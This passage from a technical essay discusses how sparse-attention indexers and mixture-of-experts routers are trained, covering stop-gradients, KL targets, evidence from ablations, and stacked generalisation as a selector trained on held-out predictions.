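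If $\pi_t$ is the softmax of the index scores, the gradient on each score is $\pi_{t,s}-p_{t,s}$. This applies to every earlier token, including those that a top-$k$ rule would have left out. Dense attention during the warm-up gives the indexer a target weight for every candidate, which avoids the problem of unexecuted routes in expert routing.

In the sparse stage, the indexer selects 2,048 tokens for each query, and all parameters train for 15,000 steps on 943.7 billion tokens. The KL loss now covers only the selected tokens:

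$$\mathcal{L}^{I}=\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_{t,S_t}\,\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(I_{t,S_t})\right).$$

DeepSeek detaches the indexer's input, so the indexer learns only from $\mathcal{L}^I$ and the main model only from the language loss. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026), which builds on this design, explains that detaching the input stops the indexer's gradients from perturbing the base model.

In September 2025, DeepSeek compared the experimental release, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, with its dense predecessor and found similar performance on short and long texts. The two models also had similar ratings on 10 November 2025 on ChatbotArena, where people vote between anonymous models' answers. In independent tests, the sparse model scored four points higher on AA-LCR, which tests reasoning over long documents, and consistently higher on Fiction.liveBench, which uses long stories.

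A model can match dense attention even though its selector gets no gradient from the language-modeling loss. But the sparse model had also trained on another 944 billion tokens, which may have hidden some of the drop in performance caused by sparsity. The comparison is also between sparse and dense attention, so it doesn't show what the stop-gradient itself contributed.

*DeepSeek-V4* keeps the indexer but first compresses every four tokens into one entry, then selects 512 or 1,024 of these entries. The smaller of its two models trains with dense attention for the first trillion tokens, briefly warms up the indexer, and uses sparse attention for the rest of training. The indexer's queries now come from a compressed vector $c_t=h_tW$ that the main attention's queries also use. A stop-gradient on $h_t$ alone would let the indexer's loss change the shared matrix $W$, so a full separation needs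 the stop-gradient on $c_t$.

### What happens without the stop-gradient

Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) at MiniMax, another Chinese company, ran the missing comparison in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*. Their indexer selects blocks of 128 neighbouring tokens, scoring each block by the highest index score of any token in it. Each group of attention heads attends to 16 blocks, always including the one that contains the current token, so the budget is 2,048 tokens, as in DeepSeek-V3.2.

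Their design has two stop-gradients, written $\mathrm{sg}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac{1}{NH}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{r=1}^{H}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\mathrm{sg}(P_i^{(r)})\,\|\,P_i^{\mathrm{idx},(r)}\right),$$

$$Q^{\mathrm{idx}}=\mathrm{sg}(X)\,W_q^{\mathrm{idx}},\qquad K^{\mathrm{idx}}=\mathrm{sg}(X)\,W_k^{\mathrm{idx}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens, $H$ is now the number of head groups, $P_i^{(r)}$ is the main attention of token $i$ averaged over group $r$, $P_i^{\mathrm{idx},(r)}$ is the indexer's distribution, and $X$ contains the hidden states that both branches read. The stop-gradient on $P$ prevents the KL loss from pulling the main attention towards the indexer's distribution. The stop-gradient on $X$ prevents the loss from affecting the main attention indirectly, through the hidden states. With both in place, the KL loss changes only $W_q^{\mathrm{idx}}$ and $W_k^{\mathrm{idx}}$.

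Lai and colleagues trained three versions of a model with 109 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens each. The first used full attention throughout. The second used sparse attention from the start, apart from a warm-up of 40 billion tokens. The third switched to sparse attention for the final 400 billion tokens, again with a warm-up.

| Benchmark | Full attention | Sparse from the start | Converted late |
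|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 67.7 | 66.6 | 66.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
| HumanEval (code) | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| RULER-32K (retrieval from long text) | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |
| VideoMME (video) | 41.1 | 45.5 | 39.7 |

After a further 140 billion tokens of long-context training, the converted model scored 72.1 on RULER at 128K tokens, compared with 72.0 for full attention. On HELMET, another long-context suite, it scored 45.9, compared with 46.5 for full attention. At a context of one million tokens, sparse attention reduces attention compute per token by a factor of 28.4.

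The ablations used a smaller model with 10.5 billion parameters. One set compared three ways of training the indexer, with sparse attention from the first step:

- With the language loss only, the index branch had value vectors of its own and added its own attention output to the layer's. This gave the language loss a path to the index queries and keys. The model kept its ability on short texts but did poorly at long-context retrieval.
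- With the KL loss only, the branch had no output. Retrieval improved, but ability on short texts fell.
- With both, the model had the best balance of the two abilities.

The failure of the language loss resembles what happens in expert routers. The gradient trains the index branch to produce a useful output but does little to train it to pick the right blocks for the main branch.

Later results from Lai and colleagues suggest that KL-only training was weak because the indexer started selecting too early, rather than because of lost attention capacity, as they first thought. The main attention sharpens rapidly in the first few hundred steps, so an indexer that selects from step zero makes nearly random choices while its target is still changing. A short warm-up with full attention improved both short-text performance and retrieval. At full scale, with the warm-up in place, removing the extra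 output made no consistent difference. MMLU went from 66.4 to 67.3, GSM8K from 77.6 to 76.4, and RULER-32K from 79.7 to 80.4. The final design therefore trains the indexer with the KL loss alone.

Another ablation removed the stop-gradient on the indexer's input. With larger weights on the KL loss, occasional spikes in the KL gradient reached the backbone (the main model), and the language loss diverged within a few hundred steps. With smaller weights, training was stable, but scores on standard short-text benchmarks gradually fell. Restoring the stop-gradient fixed both problems, even at the weights that had caused divergence.

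The formula for the leaked gradient shows what it trains the backbone to do. For token $i$ in one head group, with hidden state $x_i$ and index keys $k_j$ of dimension $d$, the part that flows through the index query is

$$\frac{\partial D_i}{\partial x_i}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\,W_q^{\mathrm{idx}}\sum_j\left(P^{\mathrm{idx}}_{ij}-P_{ij}\right)k_j.$$

A similar term flows through the keys. Without the stop-gradient, training moves $x_i$, which the rest of the network also uses, to bring the indexer's prediction closer to the main attention.

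Lai and colleagues attribute the falling scores to the backbone simplifying its attention, which lowers the KL loss without improving the indexer. The formula supports a slightly different account, because $P$ is behind its own stop-gradient and so no term directly rewards simpler attention. The loss rewards hidden states from which a small indexer can predict the attention, and attention may become simpler as a result because the main queries and keys are computed from the same hidden states. In both accounts, the KL loss trains the backbone to be easy to index, even if this makes it worse at modeling language. The published curves show language loss, gradient size and benchmark scores, so they are stronger evidence of the harm than of its cause.

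This is good evidence for keeping an auxiliary loss out of the backbone, but not against training an indexer on the language loss itself, if someone finds a better path for that signal than an extra output.

### Tokens that the indexer misses

In the sparse stage, both designs compute the KL loss only over tokens that the indexer has already selected. This saves computation, but it brings back a blind spot. Suppose that there are four earlier tokens and one attention head, and that the indexer keeps two tokens, A and B:

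| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight under full attention | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Softmax of the index scores | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Gradient on the score in the warm-up | +0.24 | +0.06 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| Gradient on the score in the sparse stage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The warm-up would raise the score of C, which has the highest attention weight. In the sparse stage, the weights of A and B rescale to 0.8 and 0.2 in both distributions, so the KL loss is zero and C stays unselected.

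The blind spot is narrower than the one in expert routing. A router has a separate row of weights for each expert, but an indexer scores every token with the same matrices, so a correction on a similar token elsewhere can raise C's score too. Selection also starts from a reasonable ranking because of the warm-up. A low KL loss in the sparse stage doesn't show how often this indirect correction is enough, so that has to be tested separately.

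Some newer indexers are trained with a loss that covers more positions. *How Much Dense Attention is Necessary?* (2026) trains an indexer to match dense attention over all earlier positions, which requires computing that attention during training. The tokens ranked 2,048th and 2,049th usually both have tiny weights, so swapping them hardly changes the KL loss, even though it changes which one the model attends to. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) therefore gives half of the weight to a ranking loss on the ordering of the top 2,048 tokens. But its targets are the scores of an existing indexer, so matching them more closely also reproduces that indexer's mistakes.

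*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) skips the dense warm-up stage and trains with sparse attention from scratch on sequences of 64K tokens. If its indexer learns only from selected tokens, as in DeepSeek-V3.2, then it never receives a direct correction for the tokens it misses.

### Attention weight as a proxy for usefulness

Even a perfect copy of the attention weights would be a proxy. Removing token $s$ from a head and rescaling the other weights changes the head's output $o_t$ by

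$$\frac{p_{t,s}}{1-p_{t,s}}\,(o_t-v_s).$$

Removing a token changes a head's output by an amount that depends on the token's attention weight and on how far its value lies from the output. A heavily attended token whose value equals the current output could be removed without changing that head's output. In *ARC-KV*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ranked tokens by this leave-one-out effect instead of by attention alone, which reduced the error in the attention output by 1.05% to 6.23% in the four cases they examined. Because the reduction was small, attention weight looks like a fairly good proxy for a token's effect within a single layer.

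The gap can be much larger when the criterion is the model's final answer. Allchin (2026), in *Learning What Matters*, built synthetic retrieval tasks in which the records that determine the answer are known in advance. Each context has 32 blocks, each holding one key-value record. Allchin trained small transformers (10.7 million parameters) on these tasks with dense attention, froze them, and then masked blocks at every layer to find which ones the answer depended on. In the simplest task, where a single record holds the answer, masking that record changed 98% of correct answers, while masking a different record chosen at random changed none.

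Allchin then trained selectors with the same architecture and inputs on two different targets. One target was the frozen model's attention at the position where it answers. The other was the causal evidence set, the records that determine the answer, after masking had confirmed that they are enough to produce it. Each selector kept 3 of the 32 blocks and hid the rest. The figures are the share of correct answers:

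| Task | No selection | Selector trained on attention | Selector trained on causal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One record holds the answer | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Same, at 4 times the training length | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Several records share a key, the last one counts | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Chain of three records | 0.99 | 0.36–0.98 | 0.99–1.00 |

In the chain task, the question names a record that points to a second record, which points to a third that holds the value. The ranges cover four frozen models, all of which solved the task almost perfectly without selection. With one of these models, the selector trained on attention always kept the first and last records but never the middle one. The frozen model had followed the pointers in earlier layers and at earlier positions, so it was no longer attending to the middle record when it answered. Swapping the loss functions but keeping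 the targets made little difference, which suggests that the target was the cause.

Where several records shared a key, every frozen model attended to at least one obsolete record on every example. This did no harm at a budget of three blocks, because the current record was usually selected too. A proxy can therefore include much useless material without causing any selection regret, if the budget has room for it.

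Larger pretrained models also attend to obsolete facts. Qwen2.5-7B answered 96% of questions about conflicting facts correctly, but gave the obsolete record more attention than the current one in 43% of cases. Gemma-2-9B answered only 56% correctly. A selector trained on causal evidence raised Gemma's accuracy to at least 98% by keeping two records and hiding the distracting ones. A selector can therefore do better than dense attention, and training it to imitate dense attention can preserve the errors.

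This probably applies less to DeepSeek's and MiniMax's indexers than the chain result suggests. Allchin's selectors choose one set of blocks for the whole computation and hide everything else, as in systems that permanently delete old tokens to save memory. DeepSeek's and MiniMax's indexers choose again for each token and layer. When Allchin selected by attention in that way, accuracy on the chain task was 0.94 to 1.00, because an earlier token could still read the middle record. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, most layers reuse an earlier layer's selection to save computation, although each token still gets its own. Allchin's experiments don't test whether this reuse brings back some of the chain failure.

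The results on pretrained models also have simpler explanations. Most of the imitation selector's deficit came from the attention sink: many heads put a large weight on the first token whatever it is, so the selector used one of its two slots on the first record. Removing that record from the target closed the gap for conflicting facts, but left a gap of 6 to 26 points for single-record retrieval in the Qwen models. No trained selector worked on chains in ordinary language with either target. KVzip, a compression method that scores tokens by how well the model can reconstruct the text from them, preserved more answers than Allchin's selector on questions about scientific papers.

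Causal labels also take more computation than attention targets, which need only a single run of the model. Allchin's procedure needs one extra run for each record in each example. Labelling 2,000 examples with 16 records took 17 minutes on one consumer graphics card, and 600 examples with 128 records took 150 minutes.

### Indexers with other targets

Other recent designs train the indexer on a target closer to the model's purpose, without needing causal labels. *Dynamic Sparse Attention* (2026) adds a lightning indexer to four frozen Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Its main loss compares the final output distributions of the sparse and dense models, and a second loss compares the attention scores in each layer. Such an indexer can learn that a heavily attended token makes no difference to the output. But the dense model is still the standard for correctness, so training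 would not teach the indexer to remove the distractions that misled Gemma.

Shen and colleagues also freeze the model. Their indexer selects tokens from which a closed-form procedure builds a compressed memory of the text, and its loss measures how well this memory reproduces the original attention outputs. They use separate sets of queries to score the tokens, to fit the memory and to compute the loss, so the indexer gets no credit for a memory that works only on the queries it was fitted to. Top-$k$ selection would normally block the gradient. They get round this with

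$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{sg}(\mathcal{L}_{\text{hard}})+\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}}-\mathrm{sg}(\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}}),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{hard}}$ uses the real selection and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}}$ a smooth approximation of it. The soft terms cancel in the value of the loss, but only the unblocked one contributes to the gradient. Here the stop-gradient helps a training signal past the selection step instead of keeping one out.

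With 10% of the memory retained, the method answered 64.7% of questions about long articles correctly. A search-based method that solves the selection problem afresh for each text reached 64.1% and took 26 times as long. The full method also merges keys and refits values, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the target. On 30 articles, the sets chosen by the two methods had an average overlap of only 0.14 to 0.20, where 1 means identical. Very different selections can apparently work almost equally well, so disagreement with a reference selection is weak evidence of regret.

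*FlashMemory-DeepSeek-V4* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the most complete separation between selector and model, but one of the least independent training targets. It trains an extra indexer on stored hidden states without loading the main model, which takes about one hour on a single GPU. The indexer predicts which parts of a long text the model will need over the next 64 tokens. Its labels come from the scores of DeepSeek-V4's own indexers. An entry counts as needed if it is among the top choices in at least 3 of 21 layers. Blocking every gradient between the selector and the model does not remove a proxy that is already in these labels. The new indexer kept only 13.5% of the memory on average, and accuracy was 0.6 points higher.

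### The model still adapts to what it reads

A stop-gradient blocks derivatives, but the selector still influences the main model by determining which tokens it reads. In DeepSeek's sparse stage, the language loss trains every main parameter to predict well from the selected tokens. If the indexer keeps missing a certain kind of token, the model learns to do without it. The indexer is then trained to match the model's attention over the selected tokens, so the two influence each other's training even though no gradient passes between them. DeepSeek intends the model to adapt to the selection, since the stage is meant to fit it to sparse attention.

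Aquino-Michaels measured how much such adaptation can compensate for poor selection, using soft gates that multiply each attention weight by a number between 0 and 1 so that the language loss can reach the selector. In the 31-million-parameter model, 50,000 steps of joint training gave a perplexity of 48.73 with learned gates and 49.83 with fixed random gates. When the same gates trained on a frozen model that had learned with dense attention, perplexity was 37.29, compared with 46.86 for random gates. The gates could learn to select well, but joint training made good selection matter much less, an effect Aquino-Michaels calls routing absorption.

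A test on Qwen3-1.7B varied how many of its 28 attention layers could adapt:

| Layers free to adapt | Perplexity, learned gates | Perplexity, random gates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.71 | 42.26 |
| 2 | 10.13 | 23.07 |
| 4 | 10.03 | 21.04 |
| 8 | 10.48 | 17.40 |

Performance barely changed with the learned gates but improved with the random gates at each increase in the number of free layers. Equal performance after joint training is therefore weak evidence that a selector chooses well. With eight free layers, random gates were still almost 7 points worse, so the adaptation was far from complete.

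Adaptation also makes agreement with attention harder to interpret. Aquino-Michaels trained new selectors to predict the most attended tokens in two frozen models, one trained with dense attention and one that had adapted to soft gates. Both selectors predicted well, with F1 scores of 0.84 and 0.80, where 1 is perfect. When the selectors then hid all other tokens, perplexity was 48.6 in the dense-trained model and 601.6 in the adapted one. Replacing soft gates with an all-or-nothing choice may have caused part of the damage, but predicting attention accurately was not enough to keep the adapted model working.

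Lai and colleagues report that their indexer recovers most of the blocks that the main attention ranks highest, but they measured this while the main model was adapting to the indexer's choices. High recovery could mean that the indexer has learned to select the blocks the model needs, or that the model has learned to rely on the blocks the indexer selects. Measuring recovery against a frozen copy of the dense model would help distinguish these explanations.

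Unlike in DeepSeek's and MiniMax's training, the gates in these experiments learned from the language loss instead of a detached KL loss. The main test also used a tiny model, whereas DeepSeek starts its sparse stage with an indexer that already works. A result from Lai and colleagues also limits how much adaptation can explain. They trained a model whose tokens could attend only to the first block and a window of recent text, with the same token budget as the indexer. This model had as much opportunity to adapt to its fixed pattern, yet its perplexity on agent tasks stayed higher throughout training than that of the model with the learned indexer.

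## Small experiments that switch gradient paths on and off

Each comparison at the scale of MiniMax's stop-gradient ablation needs another costly training run. With small models, experimenters can repeat a comparison many times and separately control what the router and the experts learn from.

### Accuracy and diversity as separate signals

*Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?*, a November 2026 study by Veselý and Jitaru, gives a mixture of experts several routers and averages the weights they propose. Every expert runs on every input, so the routers decide only how much each output counts. Let $a_m$ be the averaged weight of expert $m$, $E_m$ its output, $y=\sum_m a_mE_m$ the combined prediction and $y^*$ the target. The squared error then splits exactly into two terms:

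$$(y-y^*)^2=\underbrace{\sum_m a_m(E_m-y^*)^2}_{I}-\underbrace{\sum_m a_m(E_m-y)^2}_{D}.$$

$I$ is the average loss of the individual experts, and $D$ is their diversity, meaning how far their predictions differ from the combined prediction. A similar split holds for classification.

Suppose the target is 1 and two experts output 0.8 and 1.3. A router that minimises $I$ alone puts all the weight on the first expert, for a loss of 0.04. A router that minimises $I-D$ can use weights of 0.6 and 0.4, which give an output of 1 and a loss of zero.

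Veselý and Jitaru use stop-gradients to decide which term trains which part. With $\mathrm{sg}_\Theta$ blocking only the gradient to the experts and $\mathrm{sg}$ blocking all gradients, the two conditions are

$$\ell_{\text{on}}=I-\mathrm{sg}_\Theta(D),\qquad \ell_{\text{off}}=I-\mathrm{sg}(D).$$

The losses in the "on" and "off" conditions both have the same value as the true loss. In both conditions, the experts learn only from $I$, so each one learns to predict the target by itself. The routers learn from $I-D$ when the condition is "on" and from $I$ when it is "off".

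The study describes the "on" condition as explicitly maximising diversity, but the routers simply receive the gradient of the full task loss. The "off" condition trains them on a proxy, the accuracy of individual experts. The experiment can therefore serve as a test of proxy selection, although it wasn't designed as one. The test isn't perfectly clean, because a load-balancing penalty also reaches the routers in both conditions.

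A second switch concerns disagreement among the routers. Let $I_R$ be the average loss of the predictions that each router's weights would give alone, and $D_R$ the average disagreement of these predictions with the combined one, so that the loss is also $I_R-D_R$. In the "on" condition, routers learn from $I_R-D_R$. In the "off" condition, they learn from $I_R$ only, and the training loss simplifies to

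$$\ell=\mathrm{sg}_\Phi\left(I-\mathrm{sg}_\Theta(D)\right)+\mathrm{sg}_\Theta\left(I_R-\mathrm{sg}(I_R)\right),$$

where $\mathrm{sg}_\Phi$ blocks the gradient to the routers. The second term is always zero, but its gradient trains the routers.

### What the switches changed

The tasks were predicting bike rentals (Bikes) and wind and solar power (Energy), and classifying small images (CIFAR-10 and SVHN). The networks had two or three hidden layers of at most 48 units. For each switch, Veselý and Jitaru drew 100 random configurations and trained each one both ways.

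Letting the routers learn from expert diversity improved validation performance by about 5% on average on every task except SVHN. It also spread each input's weight over more experts on all four tasks. The formula predicts this because $I$ is linear in the weights, so minimizing $I$ for any single input puts all the weight on one expert.

The experts also became more accurate individually, although the switch did not change the form of their loss. This is probably because each expert's gradient is multiplied by its weight $a_m$, so different routing trains the experts differently. Veselý and Jitaru caution that, because the router and experts were trained jointly, they cannot credit the gain solely to better routing over fixed experts. Training both kinds of router on the same frozen experts would separate the two effects.

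The switch for router diversity made little difference. Turning it on made individual routers less accurate but more diverse, and the two effects mostly cancelled out. Only Bikes showed a small average advantage from leaving it off.

Other changes mattered as much or more. On Bikes, combining the routers' weights with an arithmetic rather than a geometric mean improved performance by 12%, and adding routers reduced the loss by up to about 10%, with little gain beyond 16. Fixed uniform weights did worse than learned routing on all four tasks. On SVHN, a single router performed 20% better than none, so the experts could not fully compensate for a missing selector.

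### Restoring the path through the choice

Since all experts run in these models, the switches don't test the path that sparse layers lack, from the choice of expert to the loss. Liu, Gao and Chen (2023), in *Sparse Backpropagation for MoE Training*, restored an estimate of it in small Switch Transformers, which run one expert per token. If the router draws expert $i$ with probability $\pi_i$ and the loss is then $\ell_i$, the gradient of the expected loss is

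$$\sum_i \ell_i\,\nabla\pi_i+\sum_i\pi_i\,\nabla\ell_i.$$

Ordinary training drops the first sum. Liu and colleagues estimate it by comparing each active expert's output with zero, so they don't need the other experts' outputs. On English–German translation, the BLEU score (higher is better) rose from 28.17 to 28.72 with two experts and from 27.81 to 28.08 with 16. The model reached the same training performance with 40% to 50% fewer updates. The method also changed how the router samples experts and added a trainable scale to their outputs, so the restored gradient may not account for the whole gain.

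### Routing dynamics with fixed and trainable experts

The way routers and experts affect each other's training is easier to follow in a mathematical model. Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, study a soft mixture with routing probabilities $p$ and a single target $y^*$. The matrix $E$ has one expert output per row, so the combined output is $y=E^\top p$. With fixed experts and half the squared error as the loss, gradient descent in very small steps moves the probabilities at the rate

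$$\dot p=-J(p)^2E(y-y^*),\qquad J(p)=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top.$$

$J$ appears twice because the loss gradient first has to become a gradient on the scores, and the resulting change in the scores then has to become a change in the probabilities. If the experts also train, a second equation joins the first:

$$\dot E_i=-\eta\,p_i(y-y^*),$$

where $\eta$ is the experts' learning rate relative to the router's.

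When the experts are fixed, a router can produce only weighted averages of their outputs. Routing collapses onto a few experts when the best such average needs only those few. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the experts output $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the target is $(0.35,-0.20)$. The closest reachable output is $(0.35,0)$, which puts weights of 0.65 and 0.35 on the first two experts and none on the third. Of 600 simulations from random starting points, 578 had settled on this pair by the end. Training is guaranteed to converge to the best average once its loss falls below that of every worse point where it could settle.

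Such a collapse is the right choice for these experts because it minimises the loss, so concentrated routing alone is not evidence of selection regret.

Xu and colleagues prove that, for every positive $\eta$, the error shrinks exponentially as trainable experts' outputs move, and the router's gradient fades before any probability reaches zero. However, slow experts behave almost like fixed ones for a limited time, so a near-collapse can last long. The proven minimum for each probability can also be tiny, because it shrinks exponentially in $1/\eta$.

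As in the earlier example with expert 3, the router stops learning once the experts have fitted the target. Its final probabilities depend on the starting point and on how fast the experts learned. But this model has only one target, so the experts can learn it without the router. Real tokens need different outputs, so the router continues to have something to learn.

### How a suppressed expert recovers

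An expert with a low probability recovers slowly even if it would now be useful. With two experts, let $p$ be the probability of the better one and $\Delta$ its advantage in the loss gradient. Then

$$\dot p=2p^2(1-p)^2\Delta.$$

At the same advantage, $p$ grows about 640 times more slowly at $p=0.01$ than at $p=0.5$. With $\Delta=1$, $p$ takes about 5,006 units of time to rise from 0.0001 to 0.25. The same rise would take 8.1 units under an update rule with only one factor of $J$, and 0.5 under one that moved the probabilities directly, so the delay in this model comes mainly from the update rule rather than from a lack of useful signal.

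A suppressed expert can recover faster when there are more experts. If the leading experts have worse gradients than the others, their scores fall and the suppressed expert gains share. This effect doesn't depend on the suppressed expert's own output and can dominate when its probability is very low, so the expert may return before the router has learned much about it.

Xu and colleagues also tested a language model with 50 to 55 million parameters, eight experts per layer, two active experts per token and no load-balancing loss. They suppressed one expert's probability in each of four middle layers, then lifted the suppression. Within 1,024 steps, the expert's average probability returned to at least 5% in 24 of 32 cases, or in 29 of 32 when the number of tokens per expert was capped. None recovered during the suppression, which mostly confirms that the suppression worked.

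Another test changed only the router's gradients after release. For one class of news text, Xu and colleagues replaced the gradients on the suppressed expert's row, $G_j$, and on a favoured competitor's row, $G_c$, with their average:

$$G_j,\,G_c\leftarrow\tfrac12(G_j+G_c).$$

This removes whatever that class of text would have taught the router about the difference between the two experts.

| Setting | Mean recovery time, normal training | Mean recovery time, difference removed | Recovered, normal training | Recovered, difference removed |
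|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on tokens per expert | 796 steps | 841 steps | 44.5% | 35.9% |
| Limit on tokens per expert | 811 steps | 870 steps | 40.6% | 32.0% |

Runs that did not recover count as 1,024 steps. The 95% confidence intervals for the delays were 31 to 58 steps and 40 to 81 steps. The removed signal thus helps recovery, but most of the experts that would have recovered with it also recovered without it. The experiment has no control that changes the gradients by the same amount in another direction, so a smaller update may explain part of the delay.

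Xu and colleagues did not test a way to speed up recovery in the language model. They set the starting probabilities with a bias, which can raise an expert's probability immediately. But a bias that is the same for every input leaves the differences in log-odds between inputs unchanged, so it can bring an expert back into use without training the router to recognize which tokens suit it.

### A second selector that copies the first

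An earlier use of a stop-gradient on a selector solved a practical problem in text generation. In *Mixture-of-Depths*, Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024) trained language models in which a router chooses which tokens each block processes, and the other tokens skip the block. In the best version, every second block processed only the 12.5% of tokens with the highest router scores. Selecting those tokens requires scores for the whole sequence, but during generation the later tokens don't exist yet.

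Raposo and colleagues tried two solutions. The first was an extra loss that pushed the router's output above 0.5 for selected tokens and below 0.5 for the others, so that a fixed threshold could replace the ranking. This worsened the language-modelling objective by about 0.2% to 0.3%. The second was a small additional network that received the router's inputs through a stop-gradient and predicted which tokens would be selected. Training this network did not affect the language-modelling objective.

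The predictor soon reached 97% to 99% accuracy, but always predicting "skip" would be right for 87.5% of tokens. At 97% accuracy, if wrong skips and wrong selections were equally common, the predictor would miss 12% of the tokens that the router selects. Still, on 256,000 held-out sequences, performance fell only slightly when the predictor replaced the ranking. The predictor's labels were the router's own choices, so the experiment showed that a separate network can copy a selector but did not show whether the selector chose well.

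In the later *Mixture-of-Recursions*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) used a similar router to decide how many times each token passes through a shared stack of layers. They compared the separate predictor with the extra loss in a 360-million-parameter model and adopted the extra loss. With otherwise equal settings, the extra loss gave a validation loss of 2.882, against 2.889 for the predictor, and an average accuracy of 40.0%, against 39.4%. With a different activation function, the predictor had the lower validation loss (2.872 against 2.993) but also the lower accuracy (36.2% against 38.8%), so the evidence against the predictor is modest.

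*Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation* (2026) argues that learned predictions may be "noisy and unstable" and instead compares each score with a running average of past cutoffs. Sparse-attention indexers still use the basic arrangement, reading detached inputs and learning to imitate another part of the model.

### Removing a selector's labels

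*Revisiting Auxiliary Losses for Conditional Depth Routing* (Lin, 2026) tested whether a similar gate benefits from explicit labels. In the last four of 12 layers, the gate sent half of the tokens through the normal feed-forward network and half through one that used less compute. The labels measured how much the lower-compute path would raise the loss over the next few tokens if all later layers used the normal path.

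Removing these labels improved the results in all three training runs for both gate designs. The best validation loss fell from 5.0636 to 5.0589 with a simple gate and from 5.0614 to 5.0597 with a more elaborate one. Lin tentatively suggests that the labels assumed the wrong conditions, because half of the tokens in each later gated layer actually take the lower-compute path.

The training formula suggests a further reason. Both paths run during training, and the gradient on the gate's decision is

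$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\cdot(h_{\text{full}}-h_{\text{cheap}}),$$

where $h$ is the layer's output and the other two terms are the outputs of the two paths. The language loss therefore already compares the chosen path with the alternative, and it does so under the routing that the later layers actually use. A router that never runs its unselected experts has no such comparison, so labels might still help it.

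Lin froze most of the model, so the main network couldn't adapt to the gate. But the low-compute path trained along with the gate, so even this experiment doesn't completely isolate selection.

### What carries over to large models

The formulas apply at any size where their assumptions hold. Training a router only on experts' individual accuracy does not reward it for combining experts whose errors cancel, whether there are two experts or 128. But large language models use top-$k$ selection and must handle many kinds of token, so the soft mixtures of Veselý and Jitaru and the single-target model of Xu and colleagues each leave out part of the problem.

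The effect sizes are less likely to carry over. Veselý and Jitaru deliberately used experts too small for their tasks, which probably makes good selection more valuable. Larger experts have more room to adapt to a poor router, as Aquino-Michaels found when more attention layers could adapt to random gates. But a large model also has far more possible selections, so a router could miss more. Lin declines to extrapolate to larger models or to joint training of the whole network.

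## Combining models on held-out predictions

A stop-gradient does not keep a selector from favouring components that have memorised their training data. Researchers who combined finished models faced this problem long before sparse layers became common. Wolpert (1992), in *Stacked Generalization*, proposed training the combiner only on predictions for examples the models had not been trained on. Stacked generalisation, or stacking, is therefore the simplest selector with a held-out objective. Its components are whole models, and the combiner weights their predictions.

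The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the data into $V$ parts, called folds.
2. For each fold, fit every component on the other $V-1$ folds and record its predictions for the fold left out.
3. Fit the combiner to predict the true outputs from these held-out predictions.
4. Refit the components on all the data. For a new input, feed their predictions to the combiner.

If the combiner is a weighted sum, step 3 chooses the weights $\alpha_j$ that minimise

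$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(Y_i-\sum_j \alpha_j\,\hat\psi_j^{(-v(i))}(X_i)\Big)^2,$$

where $\hat\psi_j^{(-v(i))}$ is component $j$ fitted without the fold that contains example $i$. A combiner that must put all its weight on one component performs ordinary model selection by cross-validation. Wolpert calls that combiner "extraordinarily dumb" and expects more flexible ones to do better, but also admits that choosing the components and the combiner is largely a "black art". *Practical considerations for specifying a super learner* (2022) credits Leo Breiman with making it more of a science in 1996, by fitting the weights with least squares and requiring them to be non-negative.

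Stacking avoids two problems of jointly trained routers. Every component predicts every held-out example, so the combiner learns from all the alternatives, not only those that ran. The components also get no training signal from the combiner, so they cannot adapt to a bad combiner, as the attention layers did in Aquino-Michaels's experiments. However, each component has to be fitted $V+1$ times, and if the combiner gives weight to every component, all of them have to run on every new input.

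### A component that memorises its training data

Suppose the output is always 5 plus or minus 1, decided by a coin flip, and the input is irrelevant. Four examples happen to alternate between 4 and 6. One component memorises them and answers with the output of the nearest stored input. The other always answers with the average of the outputs it trained on. Leaving out one example at a time gives the held-out predictions:

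| Input | True output | Memoriser, training | Average, training | Memoriser, held-out | Average, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5.33 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5.33 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4.67 |

Let the combiner give weight $w$ to the memoriser and $1-w$ to the average. The mean squared errors are

$$\text{training: }(1-w)^2,\qquad \text{held-out: }\left(\frac{4+2w}{3}\right)^2,\qquad \text{new outputs: }1+w^2.$$

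Fitting the combiner on training predictions gives $w=1$ and a measured error of zero, but its expected error on new outputs for the same inputs is 2. Fitting it on held-out predictions, with weights between 0 and 1, gives $w=0$ and the lowest possible error, which is 1. As Wolpert notes, a look-up table can reproduce noiseless training data perfectly, so a perfect fit to that data is no evidence of skill on other inputs.

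The example also shows why Breiman's constraint can matter. Without it, the combiner would choose $w=-2$, which brings the held-out error to exactly zero by exploiting the accidental alternation. The expected error on new outputs would then be 5. Held-out data had exposed the memorising component, but the combiner fitted itself to the four held-out examples instead. (For classification, Ting and Witten (1999), in *Issues in Stacked Generalization*, found the constraint unnecessary. They got good results by giving the combiner each component's class probabilities instead of only its predicted class.)

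### The oracle inequality

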